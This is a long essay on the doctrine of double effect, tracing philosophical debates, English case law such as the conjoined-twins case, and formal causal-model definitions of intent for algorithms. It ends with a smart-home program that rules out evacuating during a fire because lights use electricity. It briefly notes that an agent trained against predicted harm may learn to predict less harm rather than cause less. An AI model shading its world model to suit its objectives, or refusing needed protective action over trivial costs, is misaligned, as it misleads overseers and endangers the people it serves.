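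Bratman answers that a person decides on a whole scenario but may intend only part of it. A pilot with a personal policy of never aiming at children cannot consistently intend their deaths, so they are not part of what he intends. Rozeboom objects that this does not help a pilot who has no such policy. He suggests that someone weighing an option already has a conditional intention. In this case, the pilot intends to bomb the factory to weaken the enemy if he decides to bomb it. This intention includes the act and its purpose, but not the school. Once he has decided, he has accepted the deaths but is not trying to achieve them.

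This explains the psychological distinction without showing that it matters morally. Bratman was more interested in the psychology, and noted that one can accept the distinction without giving it so much moral weight. In 1986 the philosopher Thomas Nagel offered a reason to give it weight. A person who aims at an evil, even as a means, lets it guide his actions and has to correct course whenever he drifts away from it. Nagel thought that evil ought to repel people, so there is something especially wrong in steering towards it, as the terror bomber does when he turns round to bomb the survivors.

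### The closeness problem

Whether a harm is a means or a side effect can depend on how narrowly one describes the means. In 1967 Philippa Foot imagined a party of potholers trapped in a flooding cave. A fat man is stuck in the only exit, and the others have a stick of dynamite. If they use it, they could say that they intended only to clear the exit and merely foresaw his death, since they would be delighted if he survived. Foot thought that supporters of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse, but would have difficulty explaining where to draw the line.

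In 1980, Jonathan Bennett used similar reasoning to defend the terror bomber, although he was a critic of the doctrine. The enemy will lose heart as long as they *believe* the children are dead. The plan would work just as well if the children lay motionless until the end of the war and then got up, so the terror bomber only needs them to seem dead. Bratman's account appears to support this conclusion. If the children were unconscious and everybody took them for dead, the pilot would have no reason to come back.

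One reply is that the terror bomber cannot make the children seem dead without killing them, but the strategic bomber also cannot destroy the factory without killing the children next door. Both pilots intend to kill if people intend every unavoidable result of their means, and neither does if people intend only what their plan strictly needs. To distinguish the pilots, the doctrine requires a definition of closeness that falls between these two standards.

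One possible answer is that some harms are the means itself, described differently. Blowing a man to pieces *is* killing him, so the potholers cannot intend one without the other. This answer works less well for Bennett's children, who could in principle lie still without dying. The same difficulty affects a traditional Catholic application of the doctrine, which allows a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, foreseeing that the fetus will die, but not to perform an abortion to save her life. The surgeon acts to save the woman in both operations, and critics have argued that the death is either a side effect in both or part of the means in both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no clear solution has emerged.

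### Quinn's repair

Warren Quinn proposed in 1989 that what matters is whether the agent uses the victims, not whether he strictly intends to harm them. In *direct agency*, the agent deliberately involves people in something to further his purpose through their involvement, and they are harmed at least partly as a result. In *indirect agency*, he either intends nothing for the victims or intends something that does not contribute to their harm.

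On this definition, Bennett's argument does not help the terror bomber. Even if he only needs the children to seem dead, he wants them in the explosion because their being in it serves his purpose. The potholers likewise involve the fat man in the blast in order to get past him, whereas the children's presence in the explosion does not serve the strategic bomber's purpose.

Under Quinn's principle, direct agency needs a larger benefit to justify it than indirect agency does, but a large enough benefit may justify it. He also thought that exploiting a victim's presence, as the terror bomber does, was harder to justify than removing a victim who is in the way, as the potholers do. He treated direct agency as worse than indirect agency because people have a claim not to be forced into serving other people's purposes.

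The definition covers some acts that nobody wants to condemn. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation deliberately involves the patient in it, and if the patient dies, that involvement has contributed to her death. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade uses his own body to shield his comrades. Defenders of double effect have traditionally said that he merely foresees his death. Shelly Kagan pointed out that if someone else pushed the soldier onto the grenade to save the others, people would say that the pusher intended the harm as a means. The soldier's body plays the same part in both cases. His consent may explain why only the first is admirable, but that explanation doesn't rely on the distinction between means and side effects.

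### Permissible acts and bad reasons

Judith Jarvis Thomson objected to the role the doctrine gives to intention. She imagined a pilot asking whether he may bomb a place that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. She wrote in 1991 that it would be very odd to answer that he may if he intends to destroy the factory, but not if he intends to kill the children. That answer would have him examine his own intentions, when he needs to know what is on the ground, who will die and what the raid will achieve.

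T. M. Scanlon developed this objection in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He separated whether an act is permissible from how well the agent decided to do it. An agent's intention can reveal a serious fault in his reasoning without making an otherwise permissible act wrong. If the strategic bomber's raid is permissible, it is because the raid destroys a military target and the harm to civilians is proportionate. In the usual story, the terror bomber's raid destroys no such target, and Scanlon denied that demoralising the population by killing civilians is a military advantage that can justify their deaths. If the school the terror bomber targets stood next to an important factory, destroying both might be permissible, even though his reason for doing it would be terrible.

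A supporter of double effect can reply that Thomson's pilot does not have to examine his motives. He has not yet settled on a plan, and he can use the doctrine to decide which plans to reject. For example, "Do not kill the children in order to frighten their parents" is advice about what to do.

Intentions also affect what the pilots do after the first bombing. A commander has good reason to prefer the strategic bomber for the mission, because the terror bomber will return if the school survives. Scanlon could accept this, since he allowed that intentions may matter as evidence of what someone will do. Nagel's argument requires the stronger claim that aiming at the deaths is wrong in itself.

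Scanlon's explanation of the two raids is also open to challenge. In the story, killing the children will shorten the war as much as destroying the factory. If that is not a military advantage, Scanlon needs to say why. If he answers that the raid shortens the war by means of civilian deaths, he brings back the distinction he wanted to do without. He could treat the rule against attacking civilians as basic, but supporters of double effect think their doctrine explains that rule.

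Di Nucci argues that the story leaves out whether both pilots believe that killing the children would weaken the enemy, and that this matters. If both believe that either killing the children or destroying the factory would work, the terror bomber chose to kill children when he could have destroyed munitions. He violated a simpler duty, to avoid the more harmful of two equally effective methods. If only the terror bomber believes that killing children would work, the strategic bomber might also have targeted them had he believed it.

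Neither argument is decisive. Bombing the factory also kills the children, so it is the less harmful method only if deaths that are side effects count for less, or if the pilot could have attacked some other factory. A man who would steal if he were poor is not a thief, and similarly, what the strategic bomber would have done with different beliefs is better evidence about his character than about the raid he flew.

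Di Nucci also reports finding no evidence in his own experiments that people see a moral difference between the pilots. Where people do draw such distinctions, their moral views may influence how they describe the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bystander who can divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one workman. If he diverts it to save five people, readers tend to regard the death as a side effect. If he diverts it to save a rare wildflower, they may be more willing to say he intended to kill the workman, although the death is no more useful to him. This resembles Knobe's finding about the chairman, and it makes intuitions about such cases weaker evidence for the doctrine.

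### The strategic bomber and the criminal law

English law does not need to solve the closeness problem. The potholers and Bennett's terror bomber know that death is virtually certain, so a jury could find that they intended it, however narrowly they describe their plans. Lord Hailsham said in *Hyam* that a person must be treated as intending "the inseparable consequences of the end as well as the means". The Law Commission gave the example of a man who throws a brick at someone behind a closed window and therefore intends to break the glass.

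Under the same rule, the strategic bomber has oblique intent if he foresees the children's deaths as virtually certain, and he then needs something other than his good purpose to avoid liability. Murder is an *unlawful* killing, so he would argue that the laws of war permitted a proportionate attack on a military target. Under double effect, he did not intend the deaths, and the remaining question is whether they were proportionate, whereas under *Woollin* he may have intended them, and the court must decide whether he was justified. The two approaches can lead to the same verdict, but a legal justification requires a supporting rule of law, which may not exist.

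### Pain relief that shortens life

Doctors who treat dying patients have such a rule. The Court of Appeal's *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001) quotes several statements of it by senior judges. Lord Goff said in 1993 that a doctor may lawfully give painkillers to a patient dying of cancer, even though he knows they will also shorten the patient's life. Lord Donaldson had said that doctors can never justify using drugs with the "primary purpose" of hastening death. In 1992 a jury convicted Nigel Cox of attempted murder after he injected a dying patient with potassium chloride, which can stop the heart and does not relieve pain.

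This looks like double effect, but the judges and lawyers explained it in different ways. Lord Goff said that if the treatment is lawful, the law regards the disease as the only cause of death. That is hard to accept, because if a greedy nephew gave the same patient the same dose, nobody would say that only the cancer had killed her. The hospital's lawyer in *Re A* argued that intention means purpose, so a doctor does not intend a side effect. The textbook writers Ian Kennedy and Andrew Grubb thought that the doctor does intend and cause the death, but is not guilty because the law permits the treatment. Lord Justice Brooke, one of the three appeal judges in *Re A*, did not think it necessary to choose between these accounts.

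Such cases are rarer than the discussion suggests. According to research reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opioids do not normally hasten death when doctors use them properly. The belief that they do may have led doctors to give dying patients too little pain relief.

*Terminal sedation* is a harder test of the doctrine. Doctors make a dying patient unconscious because nothing else controls the pain, and do not supply food or water artificially. If the patient is not already about to die, dehydration makes death inevitable. Chief Justice William Rehnquist invoked double effect to defend the practice in *Vacco v Quill* (1997), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a right to assisted suicide. The physician Timothy Quill and two colleagues replied that the doctrine, applied consistently, would forbid terminal sedation, because doctors withhold food and water intending to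 hasten death. That may be true of only some doctors. A doctor might withhold fluids because they would not benefit an unconscious patient, or because he wants the patient to die sooner, and the patient's chart could be the same in both cases.

### The conjoined twins

In September 2000 the Court of Appeal considered an operation that would save one patient and kill another. Jodie and Mary, as the judges called them, were twins joined at the lower abdomen. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, and she survived only because Jodie's heart pumped blood for both through a common artery. The strain would probably kill them both within three to six months. If surgeons separated them, Jodie could expect a relatively normal life, but Mary would die within minutes. Their parents, devout Roman Catholics, could not agree to kill one daughter even to save the other. The hospital asked the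 court to declare the operation lawful.

The first judge allowed the operation, reasoning that the surgeons would merely be withdrawing Mary's blood supply. All three appeal judges rejected this argument because the surgeons would have to cut into Mary's body and clamp the artery, which is a positive act. The court therefore had to decide whether the operation would be murder.

Two of the judges, Lord Justice Ward and Lord Justice Brooke, applied *Woollin* and concluded that the surgeons would intend to kill Mary, even if they did not want her to die. Lawyers for the hospital and for Jodie relied on double effect. Ward could see how the doctrine worked when a doctor gave painkillers to a single patient, but not when the side effect of curing one patient was the death of another. Brooke agreed that it could not apply, because nobody could say that the surgeons would be acting in Mary's best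 interests.

Mangan's conditions do not require that the same person receive both the benefit and the harm. The strategic bomber does not benefit the children he kills, yet philosophers still treat him as a standard example of double effect. The judges had taken their version of the doctrine from medical cases in which one patient receives both the benefit and the harm.

On Mangan's version, the surgeons have a reasonable case. They would be trying to save Jodie by ending the strain on her heart, not by causing Mary's death. If Mary had somehow survived the separation, they would have gone on treating her. But clamping the artery that keeps Mary alive is very close to killing her. On Quinn's definition, the surgeons would also be acting directly on Mary, because they would cut into her body to free Jodie from it.

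Catholic authorities had reached different conclusions about such operations. When surgeons in Philadelphia planned to separate conjoined twins in 1977, Catholic nurses consulted their archdiocese, which reassured them with an argument from double effect. It said the surgeons would tie the weaker twin's carotid artery to protect her sister from poisons that would build up in the dead twin's blood, not to kill the weaker twin. In 2000 the Archbishop of Westminster told the Court of Appeal that a lethal assault on Mary would be a grave injustice, even to save Jodie. His submission did not discuss double effect. Brooke thought that no English court would accept the Philadelphia argument.

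With double effect unavailable, Ward and Brooke had to justify an intentional killing. The obvious candidate was necessity, but in *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884) the court had refused that defence to two shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate their cabin boy. The judges had asked who could decide whose life was worth less. Brooke thought this objection did not apply to Mary, because her condition already meant that she would die soon and nobody had selected her as a victim. He adopted three requirements from the Victorian judge Sir James Stephen. The act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, it must go no further than reasonably necessary, and the harm must not be disproportionate to the evil avoided. These resemble the doctrine's demands for proportion and for less harmful alternatives, but they do not forbid using a harm as a means.

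Ward emphasised that the surgeons owed a duty to each twin and could not fulfil both, so the law had to let them choose the lesser evil. He also compared the operation to self-defence. Mary was innocent, but Jodie was dying because Mary depended on her. He said a person may kill a six-year-old who is shooting at everyone in a playground, even though the child is too young to commit a crime.

The third judge, Lord Justice Robert Walker, did not think the surgeons would intend Mary's death. He observed that *Woollin* was about an angry father, and that the speeches in that case did not cover someone who could not achieve a good purpose without a bad result. He was nevertheless prepared to extend the defence of necessity if the operation required it, and he disliked dismissing Mary's death as a "side effect".

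"Intentionally" had a second meaning in the case. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids the intentional taking of life, and the Court of Appeal held that this covers only acts whose purpose is to kill. So on Ward and Brooke's view, the surgeons would intend Mary's death under English murder law but not under the Convention.

The surgeons operated in November 2000. Mary died and Jodie survived. Ward had limited the decision to cases in which one person's continued existence will soon kill another, saving the second will inevitably kill the first, and only the second can live independently. In *Separating conjoined twins*, a clinical law note for an English hospital trust, Wheeler (2019) doubted that surgeons could safely rely on the decision today. They might have to persuade a jury that the elements of murder were not present, or that they had a defence.

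### Four actors compared

The table adds a man who blows up an aircraft in flight to claim the insurance on its cargo, knowing that the crew will die. Like the surgeons, he would be pleased if everyone survived. On Ward and Brooke's reading of *Woollin*, he also has the same kind of intention in law as they do. The surgeons escape liability because they have a justification, which he lacks. The deaths are not his means of getting the money, but double effect still does not excuse him, because fraud is not a good end and the payment could not outweigh the crew's lives.

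| Actor | Direct intent to kill | Oblique intent to kill | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terror bomber | Yes, as a means, unless Bennett is right that he needs the children only to seem dead | Not needed if the intent is direct; present in Bennett's version | Forbids the raid, because it works through the deaths; Bennett's version needs Quinn's repair |
| Strategic bomber | No | Yes, if he foresees the deaths as virtually certain; he then needs a justification under the laws of war | May permit the raid, if the deaths are proportionate and he has tried to avoid them |
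| Insurance bomber | No | Yes, with no justification | Forbids the bombing, because it has no good end and no proportionate reason |
| Surgeon in *Re A* | No | Yes, according to Ward and Brooke; no, according to Robert Walker; lawful in either case | Disputed: arguably permits the operation on Mangan's conditions, but Ward and Brooke held that it did not apply |

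## The insurance bomb in equations: oblique intent defined for algorithms

The Law Commission explains the need for oblique intent with the example of a man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance, knowing that everyone on board will die. A jury can decide whether he intended to kill, but a programmer who wants to keep software from making similar plans needs a test precise enough to compute. Ashton (2021) used the example to write one in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*. He found that an existing definition of intention does not cover the deaths, and added a definition of oblique intent that does.

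### A causal model of the bombing

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, with an equation for each one that gives its value in terms of its causes. In Ashton's version of the example, the bomber owns the aircraft and can either plant the bomb or go shopping. Each variable is 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not:

- B: the owner decides to plant the bomb
- P: the bomb is on the plane
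- E: the plane explodes
- I: the insurer pays
- D: everyone on board dies
- S: the owner goes shopping

The equations are

P = B

S = 1 − B

E = P × U_E

I = E × U_I

D = E × U_D

The three U terms stand for things the owner does not control: whether the bomb works, whether the insurer pays after an explosion, and whether the explosion kills everyone. If he is unsure about them, the model includes his probabilities for each. Suppose first that he is sure all three equal 1.

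The equations also show what would follow from an *intervention*, in which someone fixes a variable by hand, ignoring its usual causes. Fixing I at 1 while the owner goes shopping makes the insurer pay, but the plane lands safely because payments do not cause explosions. Fixing E at 1 leads to both the payout and the deaths. Interventions therefore give a way to ask what the owner would do if he could have one result without the bomb.

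### Would he still plant the bomb?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, base their definition of intention on this question. Roughly, an agent intends a result if, had the result been going to happen anyway, the agent would have had no reason to act as it did. They assume that the agent has a *utility function*, which gives a number to every possible outcome, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

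Ashton gives the owner 100 for the payout, 1 for going shopping and an unspecified negative number for the deaths. If that number is −10, meaning the deaths matter very little to the owner, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 10 = 90 to him. Shopping is worth 1, so he plants the bomb. The table shows what shopping would be worth if various results were guaranteed.

| Guaranteed result | Utility of going shopping | At least as good as the bomb (90)? |
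|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | No |
| Payout | 100 + 1 = 101 | Yes |
| Deaths | 1 − 10 = −9 | No |
| Explosion | 100 + 1 − 10 = 91 | Yes |
| Payout and deaths | 100 + 1 − 10 = 91 | Yes |

If the payout were guaranteed, the owner would go shopping instead of planting the bomb, so the payout was a reason for planting it. If only the deaths were guaranteed, he would still plant it, so they were not a reason. The explosion also passes the test, even though he doesn't value it for its own sake, because a guaranteed explosion would bring him the money. The definition therefore covers means as well as ends.

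The last row needs an extra rule, since it appears to make the deaths part of what he intended. Let u(a) be the utility of the act *a*. Let u(a′ | X) be the utility of an alternative *a′* when every variable in the set X keeps the value that *a* would have given it. An agent intends to affect a variable by doing *a* if the variable belongs to some set X for which

(a) u(a) ≤ u(a′ | X) for at least one alternative a′, and

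(b) u(a) > u(a′ | Y) for every alternative a′ and every smaller set Y contained in X.

If the agent is uncertain, expected utilities replace the utilities. Condition (b) is a *minimality* condition, which removes anything that X does not need. The set containing the payout and the deaths satisfies (a), but it fails (b) because the payout alone also satisfies (a). No other set containing the deaths satisfies both conditions.

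The definition uses sets of results because an agent may have several sufficient reasons. Ashton imagines that the owner has two insurance policies. Suppose each pays 100, so the bomb is worth 190. With one payout guaranteed, shopping is worth only 101, and he would still plant the bomb to get the other. Under a test that considered one result at a time, he would therefore count as intending neither payout. With both guaranteed, shopping is worth 201, so he would go shopping instead, and the pair satisfies the definition. Ashton adapted the example from one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in which a man called Louis bombs a lunch table because he wants both people sitting there dead.

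Ashton's restatement of the definition changes condition (b). He compares X only with smaller sets that *contain the variable being tested*. Testing the deaths therefore means comparing "payout and deaths" with "deaths", but not with "payout". The deaths alone give −9, so the pair counts as minimal, and the restated condition implies that the owner intends to affect whether people die. By the same reasoning, the owner also intends to affect whether the pilot's hat lands in the sea. Ashton still concludes that the owner did not directly intend the deaths, which is correct under the original wording. A programmer who copied the restated condition into software could get the opposite answer.

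Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first define which variables an agent intends to affect, and then which outcome it intends. Of the values the agent thinks its act could give those variables, it intends the one with the highest expected utility. For example, a surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, and the outcome the surgeon intends is survival, even if the operation is likely to fail. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that "hopes" is sometimes a better word than "intends", for instance when someone buys a lottery ticket.

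### The modeller's choices

These calculations depend on how the world is divided into variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a loop of track. On the loop, the trolley will hit and kill a man, and his body will stop it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the bystander intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it has a single variable for both, the bystander intends his death. They think the second model is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the man being hit and surviving.

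This is the closeness problem again. A modeller who gives "seem dead" its own variable will agree with Bennett about the terror bomber. The insurance case can also go wrong if one variable stands for "the plane explodes and everyone dies", because guaranteeing it makes shopping worth 91, and the owner then directly intends the deaths. Somebody has to decide whether the explosion and the deaths are separate things before the equations can be used to determine intent.

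The modeller must also choose which alternatives to compare with the act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist, Daniel, who values schools and clinics equally. One programme supports five schools and four clinics, another supports two schools and five clinics, and each has an overhead of 1. He picks the first, which has a net value of 8. If the five schools were guaranteed, he would switch to the second programme for its extra clinic, raising the total to 9. If the four clinics were guaranteed, he would stay with the first. Comparing all the options therefore implies that he intended to support only schools. Comparing his choice with doing nothing gives the sensible answer, that he intended to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose this *reference set* and acknowledge that people may disagree about the right one. For a software agent, the natural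 comparison might be doing nothing, asking the user, or acting as a cautious technician would.

The utility function is even harder to supply. Ashton points out that it must give a value even to nonsensical situations, such as an insurance payout for a plane that never exploded. He also objects that real agents may not maximise utility and that their utility functions may be unknown. The reward used to train a policy is not a safe substitute for its utility function. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues have since revised the definition so that they could test trained systems.

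### Two ways to foresee a side effect

On the original definition, the insurance bomber can truthfully say that he did not intend to kill anyone. Ashton's definition of oblique intent is meant to deprive him of that excuse. Suppose an agent does *a* intending a result G, such as the payout. It obliquely intends a separate side effect H if either of these probabilities is greater than a threshold C, which lies between 0 and 1:

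(a) P(H | a) > C

(b) P(H | a and G) > C

Clause (a) covers a side effect that the agent thinks is almost certain to follow from the act. Clause (b) covers one that is almost certain to follow *if the agent achieves its aim*. Clause (b) resembles the Law Commission's 1993 proposal, which was based on what the defendant knew would happen if he succeeded.

The clauses give different answers if the bomb is unreliable. Suppose it has a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, and that an explosion would certainly kill everyone and produce a payout. Then

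P(deaths | bomb) = 0.015

P(deaths | bomb and payout) = 1

Clause (a) fails at any reasonable threshold, but clause (b) holds at every threshold below 1. With the utilities above, the owner would still plant the bomb, because its expected value is 0.015 × 90 = 1.35 and shopping is worth 1. On the ordinary *Woollin* direction, a jury could not find that he intended the deaths, because they were far from virtually certain. The *Model Penal Code*'s definition of knowledge would not cover him either. Yet he cannot get his money without killing everyone on board, and it seems wrong for him to benefit from having bought a bad detonator.

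Neither clause refers to the agent's utility function. An examiner who can read the agent's predictions could apply clause (a) without knowing how the agent weighs money against lives, or even exactly what it was trying to achieve. Ashton thinks this could make oblique intent easier to establish in an algorithm than direct intent. The advantage is smaller for clause (b), because an examiner has to identify G before calculating what follows from it. If the examiner can identify G only by using the earlier definition, they still need to know the utility function.

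The probabilities also don't show whether the act caused the side effect. If the sun is certain to set that evening, P(sunset | bomb) is 1, so the owner would count as obliquely intending the sunset. The verbal definition in Ashton's other 2021 paper, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, avoids this by requiring that the act, or the act together with the intended result, cause the side effect. A programmer could add the same requirement by checking that H would have been less likely if the owner had gone shopping.

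### A model of its own

Either clause can be applied only to an agent that can make predictions. Ashton lists ten requirements for an algorithm to have intentions in a legally useful sense. It must be able to partly observe the state of the world and choose actions that change it. Someone must have a workable account of probability and causation, and models that connect actions to results. The algorithm needs plans, which may depend on what it observes, and it must prefer some states of the world to others.

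The most important requirement is a *subjective causal model*, which the agent itself uses to predict the results of its actions. In Ashton's example, the police have sold the bomber fake explosives. The real probability of an explosion is zero, but he believes it is higher, so he still obliquely intends the deaths. English law treats attempts similarly. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a court can convict someone of attempting an impossible crime, and judges him on the facts as he believed them to be.

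Judging an agent by its own beliefs can also excuse it. If its model wrongly predicts that everyone on board will parachute to safety, the agent does not obliquely intend their deaths. Designers could produce such errors by accident if they penalise an agent in training whenever it predicts harm, because the weights may shift towards predicting less harm instead of causing less. Ashton warns that an algorithm could learn a model that suits its own objectives, and he requires a second, *objective* model that other people accept as accurate. A court could use the objective model to decide whether the agent took an unreasonable risk, but not to establish what the agent foresaw.

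Many learning systems have no explicit model of consequences. If a system has one, an examiner must still show that the system used it to choose the action. Otherwise, its predictions are only elicited foresight.

Ashton also compiled twelve conditions that a legal definition of intention should meet. Several of them prevent luck from deciding whether an agent intended a result. An agent can intend a result that it thinks unlikely, like the sniper who expects to miss. Its intention depends on its state when it acts, not on what it learns later or whether it succeeds. The owner has the same intention whether the bomb explodes or turns out to be a dud. Other conditions require the agent to have had a choice, to have foreseen that its action could cause the result, and to have done something towards it, since merely wanting to win a lottery is not intending to win it.

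His definition of direct intent is less successful. It requires an aim, but treats the aim as established if the agent foresaw that an available alternative was less likely to cause the result. Going shopping is less likely to kill the passengers than planting a bomb, so under this rule the owner *directly* intends their deaths, and oblique intent is not needed. A commuter who drives when he could take the train would directly intend to kill a pedestrian if he foresaw even a small chance of it. Ashton defends the rule by saying that it reflects how courts infer purpose from conduct. But courts treat a safer alternative as evidence of purpose, and a jury may decide from the rest of the evidence that the defendant had another purpose.

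### Thresholds, trivia and rescues

English courts have never translated "virtual certainty" into a number, and Ashton does not choose one for C. A low threshold would turn many reckless acts into intentional ones. A very high threshold would excuse an agent that left itself a small doubt. The choice also interacts with how the modeller describes the harm. Suppose a cargo plane has a crew of four, and each of them has an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving the explosion. Then

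P(a particular crew member dies) = 0.9

P(all four die) = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656

P(at least one dies) = 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999

If C is 0.95, an owner whose bomb is sure to explode obliquely intends somebody's death, but not that of any particular crew member or of the whole crew. In Ashton's model, D stands for the death of everyone on board, so a computer using that variable would find no oblique intent. A court trying the owner for murder would be very unlikely to let him rely on that choice of variable.

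The definition also covers side effects that nobody cares about. If the owner plants the bomb, he is certain not to go shopping, so he obliquely intends not to go shopping. Ashton calls this slightly strange but not particularly important. It causes no problem in a trial, because the charge specifies the harm and the jury can ignore everything else. But a programmer who tells an agent never to obliquely intend anything harmful has no such charge. Every action has innumerable near-certain effects, so the programmer has to list the ones that matter. An agent clearing disk space might need a rule about backups but not about the dates on folders.

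Some near-certain harms are part of a rescue, as when a father throws his child from a burning house. The criminal lawyer J. C. Smith proposed, of such a case, that people should not count as intending a result they are acting to avoid. Ashton's equations partly provide for this, because they do not allow the same variable to be both an intended result and a side effect. A surgeon who performs a desperate operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, so the patient's death cannot be an obliquely intended side effect, even if it is almost certain.

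This does not help the father with the injury, or the surgeons in *Re A*. The father is acting to prevent the child's death, but the harm he foresees is a broken leg, and a model would normally use different variables for them. An algorithm that used Ashton's test as an absolute prohibition would therefore leave the child in the fire. The surgeons intended to save Jodie, but the death they foresaw was Mary's, so on the equations they obliquely intended it, as Ward and Brooke held. Ashton accepts that a theory of intention cannot settle every such case and that some need a defence such as necessity.

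### One act or a hundred thousand

So far the owner has made one decision about one plane. A company may run the same software agent many thousands of times, with a small chance of harm in each run. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one harm in 100,000 runs is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000 ≈ 0.99995

and the company should expect about ten. If C is 0.99, no single run comes near the threshold, but the series as a whole passes it at run 46,050. Whether the harm is obliquely intended therefore depends on whether *a* stands for one action or for the whole series.

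Ashton gives a version of his test for policies. It uses an *influence diagram*, a causal diagram with separate nodes for decisions and utilities, to calculate the probability of a side effect under a complete policy. The policy specifies what the agent will do in each situation in the diagram. But the test does not automatically add up repeated runs. To represent 100,000 runs, the modeller would have to include all of them in the diagram, so the result would again depend on the modeller's choice.

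An average over situations can also hide a harm that was virtually certain when the agent acted. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent deletes every old volume, and one volume in 10,000 has a customer's only backup attached. The overall rate of loss is 1 in 10,000 whether or not the agent can see the backup. If the agent can see the backup and predicts that it will be erased, the probability of loss in that run is close to 1, and clause (a) applies to that single deletion. If the agent cannot see it, every deletion carries the same small risk.

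The rate may also reflect a shared fault. Copies of a model have the same weights, so their mistakes need not be independent. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a bug makes *every* run destroy a backup, the probability of any loss in 100,000 runs is still 1 in 10,000, although a loss would be a catastrophe. The formula for independent runs would wrongly give a probability close to 1. A company therefore has to know why its agent fails before it can calculate which harms a large deployment is certain to cause.

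The law already deals with plans that depend on future circumstances. Ashton takes an example from the legal scholar John Child, in which two hunters agree that one of them will shoot whatever comes out of the bushes. If the shooter cannot tell whether it is a person, he may kill recklessly. If they agreed that he would shoot even if he recognised a person, and he does so, he commits murder. From this, Ashton defines *ulterior intent*. An agent has it now if it foresees a situation in which it would intend a result and is committed to acting that way when the situation arises. A deployed policy that no longer learns is arguably committed in this sense. If it would erase a backup it recognised, it resembles the hunter who agreed to shoot even a person he recognised. If it deletes volumes without being able to recognise backups, it resembles the hunter who cannot tell what he is shooting. Ashton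 adds that an agent with a criminal ulterior intent might count as committing an offence as soon as it is deployed, which he compares to the "pre-crime" of *Minority Report*.

### Statistical knowledge

When every run carries the same small risk, it can be almost certain that some run will cause harm. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the American law professor Kenneth Simons addressed whether such near-certainty should count as knowledge. Someone has *individualised knowledge* if he knows that his act will harm a particular victim. He has *statistical knowledge* if he knows only that a large activity or a long series of acts will almost certainly harm somebody. Simons argued that acting with statistical knowledge is usually much less culpable.

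A construction company that puts up many tall buildings, for example, may know from accident rates that some of its workers will die, even if it takes every reasonable precaution. Few people would call its directors murderers, but they would judge a foreman very differently if he sent a man onto a scaffold he knew was about to collapse. American tort law makes a similar distinction. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law by the American Law Institute, suggests that substantial certainty of harm should count as intent only when the harm is to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of people in a localised area.

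One argument for the distinction is that adding up risks would make culpability depend on size. Suppose two builders take identical precautions, but one has a single site and the other has a thousand. Only the larger builder can be nearly certain that someone will die. If that certainty were equivalent to knowing that a particular act would kill, the larger builder would fall into a worse moral category even though it treated each worker just as well, and it could avoid that category by splitting into a thousand companies.

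The distinction cannot rest on whether the killer knows who the victim will be. A man who poisons one bottle in a supermarket doesn't know who will drink it, but he is as culpable as a man who poisons his neighbour. A defender of the distinction can answer that the poisoner performs one act that is nearly certain to kill, while the builder is certain only because he performs many acts that are each unlikely to kill. But accepting that answer would give people a reason to divide up their wrongdoing. Someone who wanted a small payment for each press of a button, and knew that each press had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a stranger, could press it 100,000 times without any single press being likely to kill.

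Perhaps the builder seems less culpable because the buildings are useful and the precautions adequate. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argued in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that culpability depends on the risks a person believes he is imposing and his reasons for imposing them. On their view, the law does not need a separate category for knowledge. The button-presser is highly culpable because he risks lives for trivial sums, and a careful builder may not be culpable at all. Their account explains both cases without counting acts, but it removes the boundary between knowledge and recklessness that Ashton's threshold is supposed to mark.

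The argument from size is weaker for software than for construction. A builder with a thousand sites has to make each one safe, so its costs rise with the number of workers it protects. A software company can often correct a policy once and install the correction everywhere. Its decision to release or keep using a faulty policy may also be a single act that is almost certain to cause harm, even though each run of the agent is unlikely to. During one run, the agent may correctly predict a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm and have no record of the other runs, but a company that reads the incident reports from all 100,000 runs knows much more.

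## The smart home that would not evacuate: double effect written into software

Researchers were writing the doctrine of double effect into software before Ashton wrote his equations for oblique intent. *Specifying Agent Ethics* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a program that used the doctrine to control a smart home. In the paper's example, when a fire breaks out at night, the program should switch on the lights and tell everyone to leave, but it rules this out because the lights use electricity.

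The program ran on Juno, a system that Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues presented in 2021. Its rules came from Martin Mose Bentzen's 2016 paper *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas*.

### The fire, line by line

The home has two actions, turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation, and it can take either, both or neither. Equations connect these actions to their consequences, as in the structural causal model of the insurance bomb:

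lights_on = turn_lights_on

people_can_see = lights_on or daylight

people_leave = evacuation_attempt and people_can_see

people_are_safe = people_leave or no danger

The printed example does not connect the fire to the danger, but Dennis's slides for AI4Industry (2023) add the missing line that if there is a fire, there is danger in the house.

Having the lights on has a utility of −1 because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a utility of 10. The paper lists no other utilities, so the rest are zero in the table.

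| Option at night | Do people leave? | Are they safe? | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither action | No | No | 0 |
| Lights only | No | No | −1 |
| Evacuation attempt only | No, they cannot see | No | 0 |
| Both actions | Yes | Yes | 9 |

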